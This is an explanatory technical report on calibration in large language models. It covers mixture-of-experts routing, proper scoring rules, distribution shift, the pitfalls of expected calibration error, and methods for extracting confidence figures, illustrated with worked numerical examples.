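# Calibrated uncertainty in large language models: mixture-of-experts methods and expected calibration error under distribution shift

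## Confidence, calibration and mixture-of-experts models

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text as a sequence of small pieces, called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. These probabilities can also indicate how reliable the model's answers are. *Confidence* here means the probability a model assigns to its answer being right, such as 0.8 for option B of a multiple-choice question. *Calibration* means agreement between that confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a model is calibrated, eight in ten of the answers it gives with 0.8 confidence are right.

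Many of the largest language models are *mixtures of experts* (MoE). While an ordinary network runs all its parts on every token, an MoE model uses a small *router* to send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called *experts*. This design is meant to save computation, but several research groups have also tried to use the router's choices to make the model's confidence better calibrated.

### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

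For a yes/no prediction, let X be the input, Y the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no) and f(X) the probability of yes that the model reports. The model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

Among all the inputs on which the model reports p, a share p must turn out to be yes. Wong, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Calibrated Mixture-of-Experts Under Distribution Shift*, start from this definition and carry it over to questions with several possible answers by looking at the top answer alone. Write ŷ(X) for the option with the highest probability and c(X) for that probability. The requirement becomes

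P(Y = ŷ(X) | c(X) = q) = q, for every confidence q that occurs.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 to four options. Its confidence is 0.7, and under the definition it is calibrated at this level if 70% of the answers it gives with that confidence are correct, even if the options it assigns 0.2 are not correct 20% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE), the usual one-number summary, also ignores these other options because it averages the gap between confidence and accuracy for top answers only.

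A model can be calibrated even if it is inaccurate or its confidence scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones. In an invented test of 100 easy and 100 hard questions, models A, B and C give identical answers, with 90 of the easy and 60 of the hard ones right, so each has an accuracy of 0.75. Only their confidence differs. All calculations are this report's own. The AUROC column gives the probability that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

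| Model | Confidence, easy / hard | Calibrated | AUROC | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 / 0.60 | yes | 0.70 | 0.165 | 0.499 |
| B | 0.75 / 0.75 | yes | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.562 |
| C | 0.99 / 0.95 | no | 0.70 | 0.230 | 0.849 |

Model B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to check. Model C ranks its answers exactly as model A does, but its confidence is 0.95 on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Someone who accepts every answer with confidence of 0.9 or above would accept 10 wrong answers from model A and 50 from model C. Model C is still easier to fix than model B. Replacing its confidence of 0.99 with 0.90 and 0.95 with 0.60 would make it identical to model A without changing any answers. Relabelling can't help model B because its confidence carries no information about which questions are hard.

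### Proper scoring rules

The last two columns of the table are *scoring rules*, formulas that turn a reported probability and the actual outcome into a loss. Wong and colleagues call a scoring rule *strictly proper* if its expected value has a unique minimum at the true probability of the outcome given the input. Reporting any other probability therefore gives a higher loss on average.

Glenn Brier proposed the *Brier score* in 1950 for weather forecasts. It is the squared difference between the reported probability p and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

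q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the reported probability, and it is zero exactly when p = q. The other term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and cannot be reduced. For questions with several options, Brier's original version sums the squared differences over all the options. It ranges from 0 to 2, while the yes/no version ranges from 0 to 1, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales.

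*Log loss*, also called negative log-likelihood (NLL) or cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Like the Brier score, it has its lowest expected value at p = q, but it penalizes confident errors more heavily and has no upper limit. When a wrong answer's confidence rises from 0.99 to 0.999, its Brier score barely increases from 0.98, while its log loss rises from 4.6 to 6.9 (own arithmetic). A few very confident mistakes can therefore dominate a model's average log loss.

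Some scoring rules look sensible but are not proper, such as the absolute difference between the reported probability and the outcome. For an event with probability 0.8, an honest report of 0.8 has an expected absolute difference of 0.32, while a report of 1 has 0.20 (own arithmetic). A model trained to minimize this difference would learn to overstate its confidence.

Language models learn their next-token probabilities by minimising log loss, a proper loss that pushes a model towards calibration, but only on the data it trains on. Proper scores measure both calibration and how well a model separates easy questions from hard ones, so a lower Brier score or log loss on its own does not establish that calibration improved. In the table, models A and B are both calibrated, but model A does better on both scores because it separates easy questions from hard ones. The difference of 0.0225 between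 their Brier scores comes entirely from this separation. Model C's Brier score is 0.065 higher than model A's, entirely because of miscalibration.

### Epistemic uncertainty and distribution shift

A confidence of 0.5 can reflect randomness in the outcome or a lack of knowledge or data, which is called *epistemic uncertainty*. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads 0.5, and no further study will improve that estimate. Someone who has never heard of a town may also give 0.5 to the claim that it lies north of Paris, but a map would settle the matter. The probability alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is behind it. Li and Wicker (2026) argue in *Variational Routing* that the usual way of training and running large models, with one fixed set of weights and one fixed path through the network, obscures epistemic uncertainty and yields overconfident predictions on inputs unlike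 the training data.

Inputs unlike the training data are one case of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data used to fit a model and the data it receives in use. Researchers usually distinguish three kinds. In covariate shift, the mix of questions changes but the right answer to each question stays the same, as when a model fitted on general knowledge starts to receive medical questions. In label shift, some answers become more or less common but the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before, as when a disease spreads but its symptoms don't change. In concept shift, the right answer to the same input changes, as when an election replaces a prime minister.

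Even a shift that changes only the mix of questions, and not the model or the correct answers, can spoil calibration, because calibration is an average over the questions asked. Suppose a model reports a confidence of 0.8 on all history and medicine questions, and gets 90% of the history questions and 70% of the medicine questions right. It is calibrated on an even mix of the two, where its accuracy is 80%. On medicine questions alone, its confidence is still 0.8 but its accuracy is only 70%.

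### One mixture-of-experts layer, step by step

A modern language model is a stack of dozens of near-identical layers. In each layer, an attention mechanism first moves information between tokens, then a feed-forward network transforms each token's vector separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces that feed-forward network with N smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), a master's thesis at Imperial College London, describes the computation for one token as follows.

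1. The layer receives the *token vector* u, a list of numbers that represents the token at this depth.
2. The router holds one learned vector for each expert. The dot product of u with an expert's vector gives that expert's *logit*, an unnormalised score.
3. A *softmax* turns the N logits into positive numbers that sum to one: each expert's share is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of all N exponentials.
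4. The *top-K choice* keeps the K experts with the largest shares and drops the rest. The layer rescales the kept shares so that they sum to one again.
5. The K chosen experts each process u, and the layer adds up their output vectors, multiplied by the rescaled shares.

With four experts, K = 2 and a token vector u = (1, 2), the numbers might look like this (invented values, own arithmetic):

| Expert | Router vector | Logit | Softmax | Weight after top-2 | Expert's output |
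| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (0, 1) | 2.0 | 0.61 | 0.73 | (4, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.27 | (0, 2) |
| 3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0 | not computed |
| 4 | (1, −1) | −1.0 | 0.03 | 0 | not computed |

The weighted sum is 0.73 × (4, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2) = (2.92, 0.54). The layer adds this to its input vector and passes the result to the next layer. It saves computation by not running experts 3 and 4.

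Published formulas differ in whether they rescale the chosen experts' weights to sum to one, which matters for some of the methods built on them. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026), a survey, applies the softmax to the chosen experts' logits only. This gives the same 0.73 and 0.27 as rescaling, which cancels whatever the dropped experts contributed. The formula in Li and Wicker (a different Li) does not rescale, so the weights stay at 0.61 and 0.22 and the sum is the shorter vector (2.44, 0.45). Without rescaling, a router that spreads its shares widely also weakens the experts' joint contribution, whereas with rescaling only the balance among the chosen experts matters.

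The 0.61 in the softmax column is expert 1's share of the routing weight for one token in one layer. It is not a confidence, because nothing in the training ties it to the chance that the model's eventual answer is right. A model with 30 MoE layers also makes 3,000 routing choices over a 100-token answer (own arithmetic), so anyone who wants a single uncertainty figure from the routing weights has to decide how to combine them.

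### Hard, soft and top-K routing

*Hard routing* sends each input to a single expert. In the example, expert 1 would receive weight 1 and the others 0. *Soft routing* runs every expert and averages their outputs using the router's weights, here 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. *Top-K routing* runs only the K experts with the highest scores. It averages their outputs as soft routing does, but as with hard routing, a slight change in the token vector can replace one expert with another at the cut-off.

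Li's survey traces soft routing, the oldest of these methods, to 1991 work by Jacobs and colleagues, in which a gating network learned to weight several local experts. Every expert contributed to every prediction, so doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. Shazeer and colleagues avoided this with sparse top-K routing, which runs only K of the routed experts for each token. Switch Transformer uses one expert per token, while Mixtral uses two of eight. Sparse routing lets a model have many more parameters than it uses for any one token. DeepSeek-V2 activates 21 billion of its 236 billion parameters per token, and Kimi K2 activates 32.6 billion of its 1.04 trillion, using 8 of 384 experts. Some designs, including DeepSeek-V2, also have shared experts that run on every token regardless of the router's choices.

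MoE is now the normal design for large models whose makers publish the architecture. Li and Wicker found that all 18 non-proprietary models in the top 50 on LMArena, a public leaderboard of language models, were MoE. They came from the Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral families. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a curated catalogue of model designs, included 93 architectures dated 2026 as of late November. Of these, 71 are MoE and 22 are dense, meaning that the whole network runs on every token (own count). No dense model in that group exceeds 33 billion parameters. The proportion is only a rough guide because the catalogue doesn't cover every model and includes some that derive from others on the list. Neither count covers proprietary models.

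Raschka's entries also show how far current designs have moved from the textbook mixture-of-experts layer. Kimi K3 activates 16 of 896 experts per token, while a small model from Zyphra activates one. A Tencent model scores its experts with a sigmoid, which rates each expert separately, instead of a softmax, whose scores must sum to one. DeepSeek V4 uses hash-based routing. A method that estimates uncertainty from softmax scores would need changes to work on some of these models.

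### Mixing vectors and mixing predictions

"Mixture" refers to two different operations in this literature. In the setting that Wong and colleagues analyse, every expert f_k is a complete predictor with a probability of its own, and the model averages the finished predictions:

f(x) = r₁(x)f₁(x) + … + r_K(x)f_K(x),

where r_k(x) is the router's weight on expert k, the weights sum to one, and K here counts all the experts. If two experts report 0.9 and 0.5 and the weights are equal, the mixture reports 0.7. Since each expert states a probability, one can ask of each whether it is calibrated.

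An expert inside a language model outputs a vector, not a probability. The layer combines this vector with others and passes the result to the layers above. As Li's thesis describes, the model computes next-token probabilities only at the end, by applying a linear map from the last layer's vector to one logit per vocabulary token, then a softmax over those logits. The terms "calibrated" and "miscalibrated" therefore don't directly apply to an expert in, for example, the twelfth of thirty layers.

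The two operations give different answers even in the simplest case. If the blended vector went straight to the final linear map, blending vectors would amount to averaging logits. Two experts that would produce 0.9 and 0.5 if each acted alone have log-odds of 2.20 and 0. These average to 1.10, which gives a probability of 0.75, whereas averaging the probabilities gives 0.70 (own arithmetic). In a real model, further attention and feed-forward layers come between, and no formula this simple connects an expert's output to the final confidence. Wong and colleagues prove that individually calibrated experts can form a miscalibrated mixture under soft routing, but their theorem concerns averages of finished predictions, so applying it to the layers of a language model requires a further argument.

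## How expected calibration error is computed and what it hides

Calibration is defined by how often a model is right at each exact confidence. A real test can't measure this directly, because a model that can report any number between 0 and 1 may use a value such as 0.8137 only once, and a single answer is either right or wrong. Researchers therefore group answers of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the fraction of its answers that are right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) summarizes these comparisons in one number.

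Later papers credit the measure to *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2015), which proposes a way to correct the output of yes/no classifiers. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues, 2019) points out that the 2015 paper left open how to divide predictions into bins and how to handle more than two classes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) settled the first question by using bins of equal width and the second by using only the top answer's confidence.

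### The formula and a worked case

The computation takes four steps.

1. Record each answer's confidence and whether the answer is right.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into M bins of equal width, usually 10 to 20, and put each answer in the bin that contains its confidence.
3. For each bin B_m, compute the accuracy acc(B_m) and the mean confidence conf(B_m).
4. Average the absolute gaps between the two, weighting each bin by its share of the n answers:

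ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only three confidence levels (invented numbers, own arithmetic):

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Contribution to ECE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | −0.05 | 0.005 |

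The ECE is 0.11. Most of it comes from the answers at 0.95, where the model is overconfident.

A *reliability diagram* plots the same figures, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, trace the diagram to tables that meteorologists were compiling by 1920. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. In the worked case, the point at 0.95 confidence is well below the diagonal, at an accuracy of 0.80, and the point at 0.55 is slightly above it. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn, so the 10 answers at 0.55 look as important as the 60 at 0.95.

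### ECE and the mean gap

The model's mean confidence in the worked case is 0.85 and its accuracy is 0.75, so on average it is overconfident by 0.10. ECE is slightly higher, at 0.11, and it can never be lower than this mean gap. Write w_m for bin m's share of the answers and d_m for its mean confidence minus its accuracy. Then

mean confidence − accuracy = Σ_m w_m d_m, and ECE = Σ_m w_m |d_m|.

The absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values, so |mean confidence − accuracy| ≤ ECE. The two sides are equal when no two bins err in opposite directions. In the worked case, the answers at 0.55 are underconfident, so they subtract 0.005 from the mean gap but add 0.005 to ECE, which accounts for the difference of 0.01.

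For any choice of bins, ECE is at least as large as the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and with a single bin it equals that gap. This bound is useful for checking published results. For example, a model with a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.70 can't have an ECE of 0.08 on the same answers, because the gap is 0.15.

### Zero error without calibration or without information

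A constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy gives an ECE of zero. In the worked case, answers at 0.95 confidence were right more often than answers at 0.55. Replacing all 100 confidences with the overall accuracy, 0.75, would bring ECE to zero but discard that information, lowering AUROC from 0.59 to 0.50, which is chance (own arithmetic).

ECE can also be zero for a badly calibrated model, because opposite errors cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with a confidence of 0.81, of which 49 are right, and another 50 with a confidence of 0.89, of which 36 are right. It is underconfident by 0.17 on the first group and overconfident by 0.17 on the second. With ten bins, all 100 answers fall between 0.8 and 0.9, where the mean confidence and the accuracy are both 0.85, so ECE is zero. With fifteen bins, an edge at 0.867 separates the two groups and ECE is 0.17 (own arithmetic).

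In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove that for any set of bins and a model whose confidence varies continuously, there is a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. In every bin, the model's confidence is too low half the time and too high the other half. They also prove that the binned error never exceeds the true error when the test set is unlimited. This follows from the same inequality as for the mean gap, because merging answers into one bin lets their errors cancel.

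Narrower bins help only if the opposite errors occur at different confidences. The earlier model reports 0.8 on all history and medicine questions, which is too low for one subject and too high for the other. On an even mix of the two, its ECE is zero however narrow the bins are. Finding the error requires computing ECE separately for each subject. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists measures meant for such cases, including proximity-informed ECE, which considers both the model's confidence and how close an input is to other data.

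### How much the choice of bins matters

Kumar and colleagues tested how the number of bins affects measured calibration error on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They took an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy, corrected its confidence using 20,000 images, placed the bin edges using another 5,000 and measured the remaining error on a further 25,000. Their main measure is the square root of the average squared gap, so it isn't directly comparable with ECE. With 15 bins, it was about 0.02. With finer bins, they found that the true error was at least twice as large. They report similar findings for ECE itself and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image set with ten classes.

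Nixon and colleagues found that the bins affect some methods more than others, which distorts comparisons between methods. They compared two forms of *histogram binning*, a correction that replaces each confidence with the accuracy of its bin on held-out data. One form pools all classes and the other treats each class separately. They scored both with ordinary ECE and with a version that computes the error class by class.

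| ImageNet | No correction | Pooled correction | Class-by-class correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| Class-by-class ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

The class-by-class correction is worse than no correction when measured by ordinary ECE, but the best of the three when measured by class-by-class ECE. Each correction scores well on the measure that groups answers the same way it does. Nixon and colleagues found the same pattern when they fitted corrections directly to different calibration measures and scored them all by ECE. On ImageNet, corrections fitted to measures with equal-width bins, which ECE also uses, had an average ECE of 0.032, compared with 0.048 for corrections fitted to measures with equally filled bins. A low ECE is therefore weaker evidence for a method tuned on ECE.

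### Why small test sets inflate ECE

A perfectly calibrated model still has a nonzero ECE on a finite test set, because chance puts its accuracy in each bin a little above or below its average confidence. ECE uses the absolute values of these differences, so they add up instead of canceling out.

For a bin of n answers, each right with probability p, the measured accuracy has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). The average distance of a bell-shaped variable from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, of its standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore about

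0.8 · √(p(1−p)/n).

At 75% accuracy on 500 questions, this gives 0.015 for a single bin. With ten bins of 50 questions each, the expected gap in each bin rises to 0.049, and so does the expected ECE, which is the average of these gaps. In general, the spurious error is proportional to the square root of the number of bins and inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions. The table shows the expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated model, assuming 75% accuracy and the same number of answers in each bin (own arithmetic).

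| Questions | 1 bin | 10 bins | 15 bins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 0.024 | 0.077 | 0.095 |
| 500 | 0.015 | 0.049 | 0.060 |
| 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.011 | 0.013 |

Getting the spurious error down to 0.01 takes about 1,200 questions with one bin and 12,000 with ten. Real models often have less spurious error than the table suggests because their answers aren't spread evenly across bins. Nixon and colleagues note that network predictions are typically very confident, so one or two bins usually contribute most of the ECE. If 400 of the 500 answers fall into one bin and 25 into each of four others, the expected spurious error drops from 0.049 to about 0.028 (own arithmetic).

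This bias raises ECE more for some models than for others, so subtracting one model's ECE from another's does not remove it. Again with 500 questions and ten equal bins, the expected ECE is 0.049 for a calibrated model and 0.064 for one that is overconfident by 0.05 in every bin, so a true difference of 0.05 shows up as 0.015. The calibrated model's measured ECE also varies between test sets with a standard deviation of about 0.012 (own arithmetic), so ECE can easily rank the two models in the wrong order on a test of this size.

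### Equal-mass bins and debiased estimates

*Equal-mass bins* each hold the same number of answers. If 900 of 1,000 answers have a confidence above 0.9, ten equal-width bins put all 900 in the top bin, where opposite errors can cancel. Ten equal-mass bins split them into nine bins of 100. Equal-mass binning also avoids nearly empty bins, whose measured accuracy is mostly noise.

Roelofs and colleagues compared the two schemes in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), using simulated data modelled on three image sets. Equal-mass bins consistently gave less bias. The best results came from using as many equal-mass bins as possible while accuracy still rose from each bin to the next. When Nixon and colleagues varied the number of bins from 10 to 50, the ranking of correction methods stayed much more stable with equal-mass bins.

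Equal-mass bins reduce the sampling bias without removing it. A *debiased estimator* also subtracts an estimate of the error that chance alone would produce. Kumar and colleagues analyse one from meteorology, which works on squared gaps:

Σ_b (n_b / n) · [ (conf_b − acc_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1) ],

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b. The first term in the brackets is the measured squared gap and the other is the estimated variance of the measured accuracy. In the worked case, the squared gaps average 0.0145. The correction lowers this to 0.0080, which brings its square root down from 0.120 to 0.090 (own arithmetic). The gap at 0.95 barely changes, since 60 answers are enough to establish a difference of 0.15. The gaps at 0.75 and 0.55 become negative after the subtraction, because a calibrated model would typically show larger ones by chance on 30 and 10 answers.

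Kumar and colleagues prove that the number of test answers required is proportional to the number of bins, B, for the uncorrected estimate, but only to √B for the debiased one. They checked this on CIFAR-10 by repeatedly drawing small samples from a set of 7,000 images and comparing each estimate with the calibration error on the full set. The debiased estimates were much closer, especially with small samples or many bins.

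A heuristic correction for ECE itself simulates new accuracies for each bin, drawn from a bell curve around the measured accuracy. It then takes the average amount by which the simulated ECE exceeds the measured ECE and subtracts it from the measured ECE. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) replaces the random draws with an integral, which is faster to compute.

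The heuristic removes only part of the bias, because the simulation starts from accuracies that already contain chance errors. For a perfectly calibrated model on 500 questions and ten equal bins, it lowers the expected ECE from 0.049 to about 0.029 (own arithmetic). *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* notes that debiased estimates can also be slightly negative, but still recommends them for testing whether a model is calibrated, since tests using the uncorrected estimate reject well-calibrated models too often.

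### Smooth calibration error

Bins have hard edges, so a tiny change in confidence can move an answer from one bin to another. Even without bins, tiny changes in confidence can make ECE jump. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.5 and gets half of them right, its ECE is zero. If the confidence of the right answers then rises to 0.501 and that of the wrong ones falls to 0.499, its ECE becomes 0.499 (own arithmetic), because the model is now always right at 0.501 and always wrong at 0.499. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues, 2024) works out exactly where such jumps occur.

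Błasiok and Nakkiran's *smooth ECE* removes the jumps by replacing bins with a sliding average. At each confidence level from 0 to 1, it averages the differences between outcome and confidence over all answers, giving more weight to answers with confidence near that level. It then adds up the absolute values of these averages, weighting each by how many answers lie nearby.

The result depends on the width of the sliding average, so the method needs a rule for choosing the width. Widening the average never increases the error, so exactly one width equals the error it gives, and Błasiok and Nakkiran report that value. In the example with 0.499 and 0.501, it is about 0.02 (own arithmetic). This fits the model much better than 0.499 does, because a tiny adjustment would calibrate it.

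They also relate smooth ECE to the *distance to calibration*, which is roughly the smallest average change in confidence that would make the model calibrated. If this distance is d, smooth ECE lies between d/2 and 2√d. These limits are wide, so a smooth ECE of 0.05 is compatible with any distance from about 0.0006 to 0.10 (own arithmetic). Smooth ECE values also aren't interchangeable with ECE values. In Błasiok and Nakkiran's opening illustration, the same data give an ECE of 0.161 with 15 bins and a smooth ECE of 0.138.

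Even with smoothing, the model that always reports 0.75 has a calibration error of zero. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) therefore argues for plotting *sharpness*, roughly how informative the confidences are, next to calibration. In its experiments, two correction methods reduced sharpness by different amounts, and it was hard to choose between them from the smooth diagrams alone.

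### Maximum calibration error

Expected calibration error is an average, so it can hide one badly calibrated bin among many good ones. *Maximum calibration error* (MCE) reports the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in the worked case. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average.

MCE's weakness is that a single answer can determine it. Suppose the worked case gains one right answer with a confidence of 0.35. That answer is alone in its bin, where accuracy is 1, so MCE rises from 0.15 to 0.65, while ECE rises only from 0.110 to 0.115 (own arithmetic). Guo and colleagues report similar jumps. For one small network on CIFAR-10, Pakdaman Naeini and colleagues' correction method raised MCE from 0.080 to 0.824. Guo and colleagues comment that MCE seems very sensitive to the binning and less suited to small test sets.

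### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score and log loss need no bins. Each averages one score per answer, so a small test set makes them noisier but doesn't bias them upward. They also count errors that cancel in ECE. For the 100 answers at 0.81 and 0.89, the Brier score is 0.140, while reporting 0.85 for every answer would give 0.128 (own arithmetic).

The *Brier decomposition* separates the two things that the Brier score mixes, calibration and the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Write acc for the overall accuracy and w_b for the share of answers at confidence level b. If all answers in a group have the same confidence, then

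Brier score = Σ_b w_b (conf_b − acc_b)² − Σ_b w_b (acc_b − acc)² + acc(1 − acc).

The first sum is the miscalibration, called *reliability* even though a lower value is better. The second sum, which is subtracted, is the *resolution*, and it is larger when the groups' accuracies are further apart. The last term, the *uncertainty*, depends only on the overall accuracy. The table shows this decomposition for the worked case and two relabelled versions of it (own calculations).

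| Confidences | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95, 0.75, 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.0145 | 0.0045 | 0.1875 | 0.1975 | 0.637 |
| 0.75 throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.562 |
| 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.0045 | 0.1875 | 0.1830 | 0.551 |

ECE can't distinguish the last two rows, but both proper scores are better for the model that keeps its three levels. Both scores are worse for the original confidences than for a constant confidence of 0.75, because the original model's miscalibration hurts its scores more than its slight ability to separate right from wrong answers helps them.

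For a model with continuous confidences, estimating the reliability and resolution terms requires bins, which brings back the problems with binning and small samples. The total score avoids these problems. Guo and colleagues observed that during the last part of training an image classifier, its log loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A model can therefore become more accurate and less well calibrated at the same time, and a ranking by accuracy would miss the loss of calibration. Nixon and colleagues add that the best setting for a correction depends on which measure it is meant to minimise. The temperature (a number that softens or sharpens a model's probabilities) that minimised calibration error was not the one that minimised log loss.

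### Several wordings of one answer

All these measures assume that each answer has one confidence score and can be reliably marked right or wrong. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, but a language model can express the same answer in many ways.

Asked who wrote *Frankenstein*, a model might assign a probability of 0.50 to "Mary Shelley", 0.25 to "It was Mary Shelley" and 0.05 to "Shelley". If the model is right on 80% of such questions, it looks underconfident by 0.30 when confidence is defined as the probability of the most likely wording, but perfectly calibrated when confidence is defined as the combined probability of all three, which is 0.80. Longer answers also tend to have lower probabilities, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A 20-token sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.97 has a probability of 0.54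 (own arithmetic).

Adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings fixes this, but someone has to decide which wordings are equivalent. "Shelley" alone could mean Mary Shelley or her husband Percy. Merging too many wordings makes the confidence too high, and merging too few makes it too low.

Multiple-choice tests avoid most of the difficulty because the answer is a single letter, but evaluators must still decide whether to rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to one. A model may give 0.72 to the letter B, 0.18 to the other letters combined and 0.10 to words that would begin a sentence. Its confidence in B is then 0.72 without rescaling and 0.80 with it. Two papers can therefore report different ECEs for the same model on the same questions.

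### Graders that make mistakes

Free-text answers also need a grader, often another language model. Suppose the grader rejects a share a of the right answers and accepts a share b of the wrong ones. If the true accuracy at some confidence is p, the measured accuracy is

p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b.

Suppose a grader marks 5% of correct answers wrong (a = 0.05) and 10% of wrong answers correct (b = 0.10). A perfectly calibrated model will then appear to be 90.8% accurate when its confidence is 95%, and 52.5% accurate when its confidence is 50% (own arithmetic). It looks overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when its confidence is low. A larger test doesn't help, because the grader keeps making the same mistakes. Wrong entries in the answer key have the same effect.

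If a hand-checked sample gives the rate at which the grader rejects right answers (a) and the rate at which it accepts wrong ones (b), the true accuracy p can be recovered by subtracting b from the measured accuracy and dividing by 1 − a − b. This works only if both rates are the same at every confidence level, which is doubtful when the grader and the model make the same mistakes. In the worked case, the model's true accuracy at 0.95 confidence is 0.80. If the grader accepts half of the wrong answers there because it makes the same mistakes as the model, and rejects 5% of the right ones, the measured accuracy is 0.86. The apparent overconfidence falls from 0.15 to 0.09 (own arithmetic).

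### Confidences on round numbers

When a model states its confidence in words, it tends to use a few round values such as 80%, 90% and 95%. Many answers then fall exactly on the edge between two bins, so the expected calibration error depends on which bin includes that edge. Guo and colleagues' bins include their upper edge, so 90% is grouped with the values just below it. The bins in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* include their lower edge, so 90% is grouped with 95%.

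Suppose a model gives 50 answers at 0.90 confidence, 40 of them right, and 50 at 0.95, all of them right. With ten bins, Guo and colleagues' convention puts the two groups in separate bins and gives an ECE of 0.075. The other convention puts them in the same bin, where their errors partly cancel, and gives 0.025 (own arithmetic).

Equal-mass bins also cause problems here. If 70 of 100 answers have a confidence of 0.90, dividing the answers into ten bins of ten splits identical confidences arbitrarily. For a calibrated model, the expected gap in each of these small bins is about 0.07, compared with 0.03 if the 70 answers stay together (own arithmetic). Because the 70 answers all have the same confidence, splitting them adds noise and no information.

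It is better to give each stated value its own bin. Błasiok and Nakkiran recommend aligning bins with the stated values when forecasters use only a few probabilities, as in the Finnish rain forecasts they test, which come in multiples of 10%. The same rule suits a language model that states round numbers, provided that each value occurs often enough to estimate its accuracy reliably, which five answers at 73% would not allow.

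## Ways to get a confidence figure from a language model

Calibration error compares confidence with accuracy, but there is no single agreed way to measure a language model's confidence in an answer. An evaluator can use the probability the model assigns to an answer letter, ask the model for a percentage, count how often repeated answers agree, or train a classifier to predict whether the answer is right. These methods can give widely different figures for the same question. They can also require very different amounts of extra work, from none beyond the answer itself to ten extra answers per question or several days of training.

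### The probability of the answer letter

For a multiple-choice question, the evaluator gives the model the question, the lettered options and a cue such as "Answer:". The model computes a logit for every token that could come next. *Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) keeps only the logits of the option letters and applies a softmax to them. For example, logits of 3.0, 1.5, 0.5 and 0 for A to D give probabilities of 0.74, 0.16, 0.06 and 0.04 (own arithmetic), so the model's answer is A with a confidence of 0.74. The method needs only the one pass through the model that answering the question already requires, but the evaluator must have access to the logits.

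In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested this method on Anthropic models with 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. On the multiple-choice tasks of BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests, larger models were better calibrated, and adding solved examples to the prompt also improved calibration. The largest models were well calibrated even on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions, as long as the prompt listed all the options.

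A high probability for A means only that A looks better than the other listed options. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether the models could also recognise that no option was right by replacing the last option with "none of the above" on MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects. Accuracy and calibration both fell sharply. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and adding 20 solved examples to the prompt didn't help.

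The same probability can also correspond to very different accuracy in different models. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), which used US medical licensing questions, answers that GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

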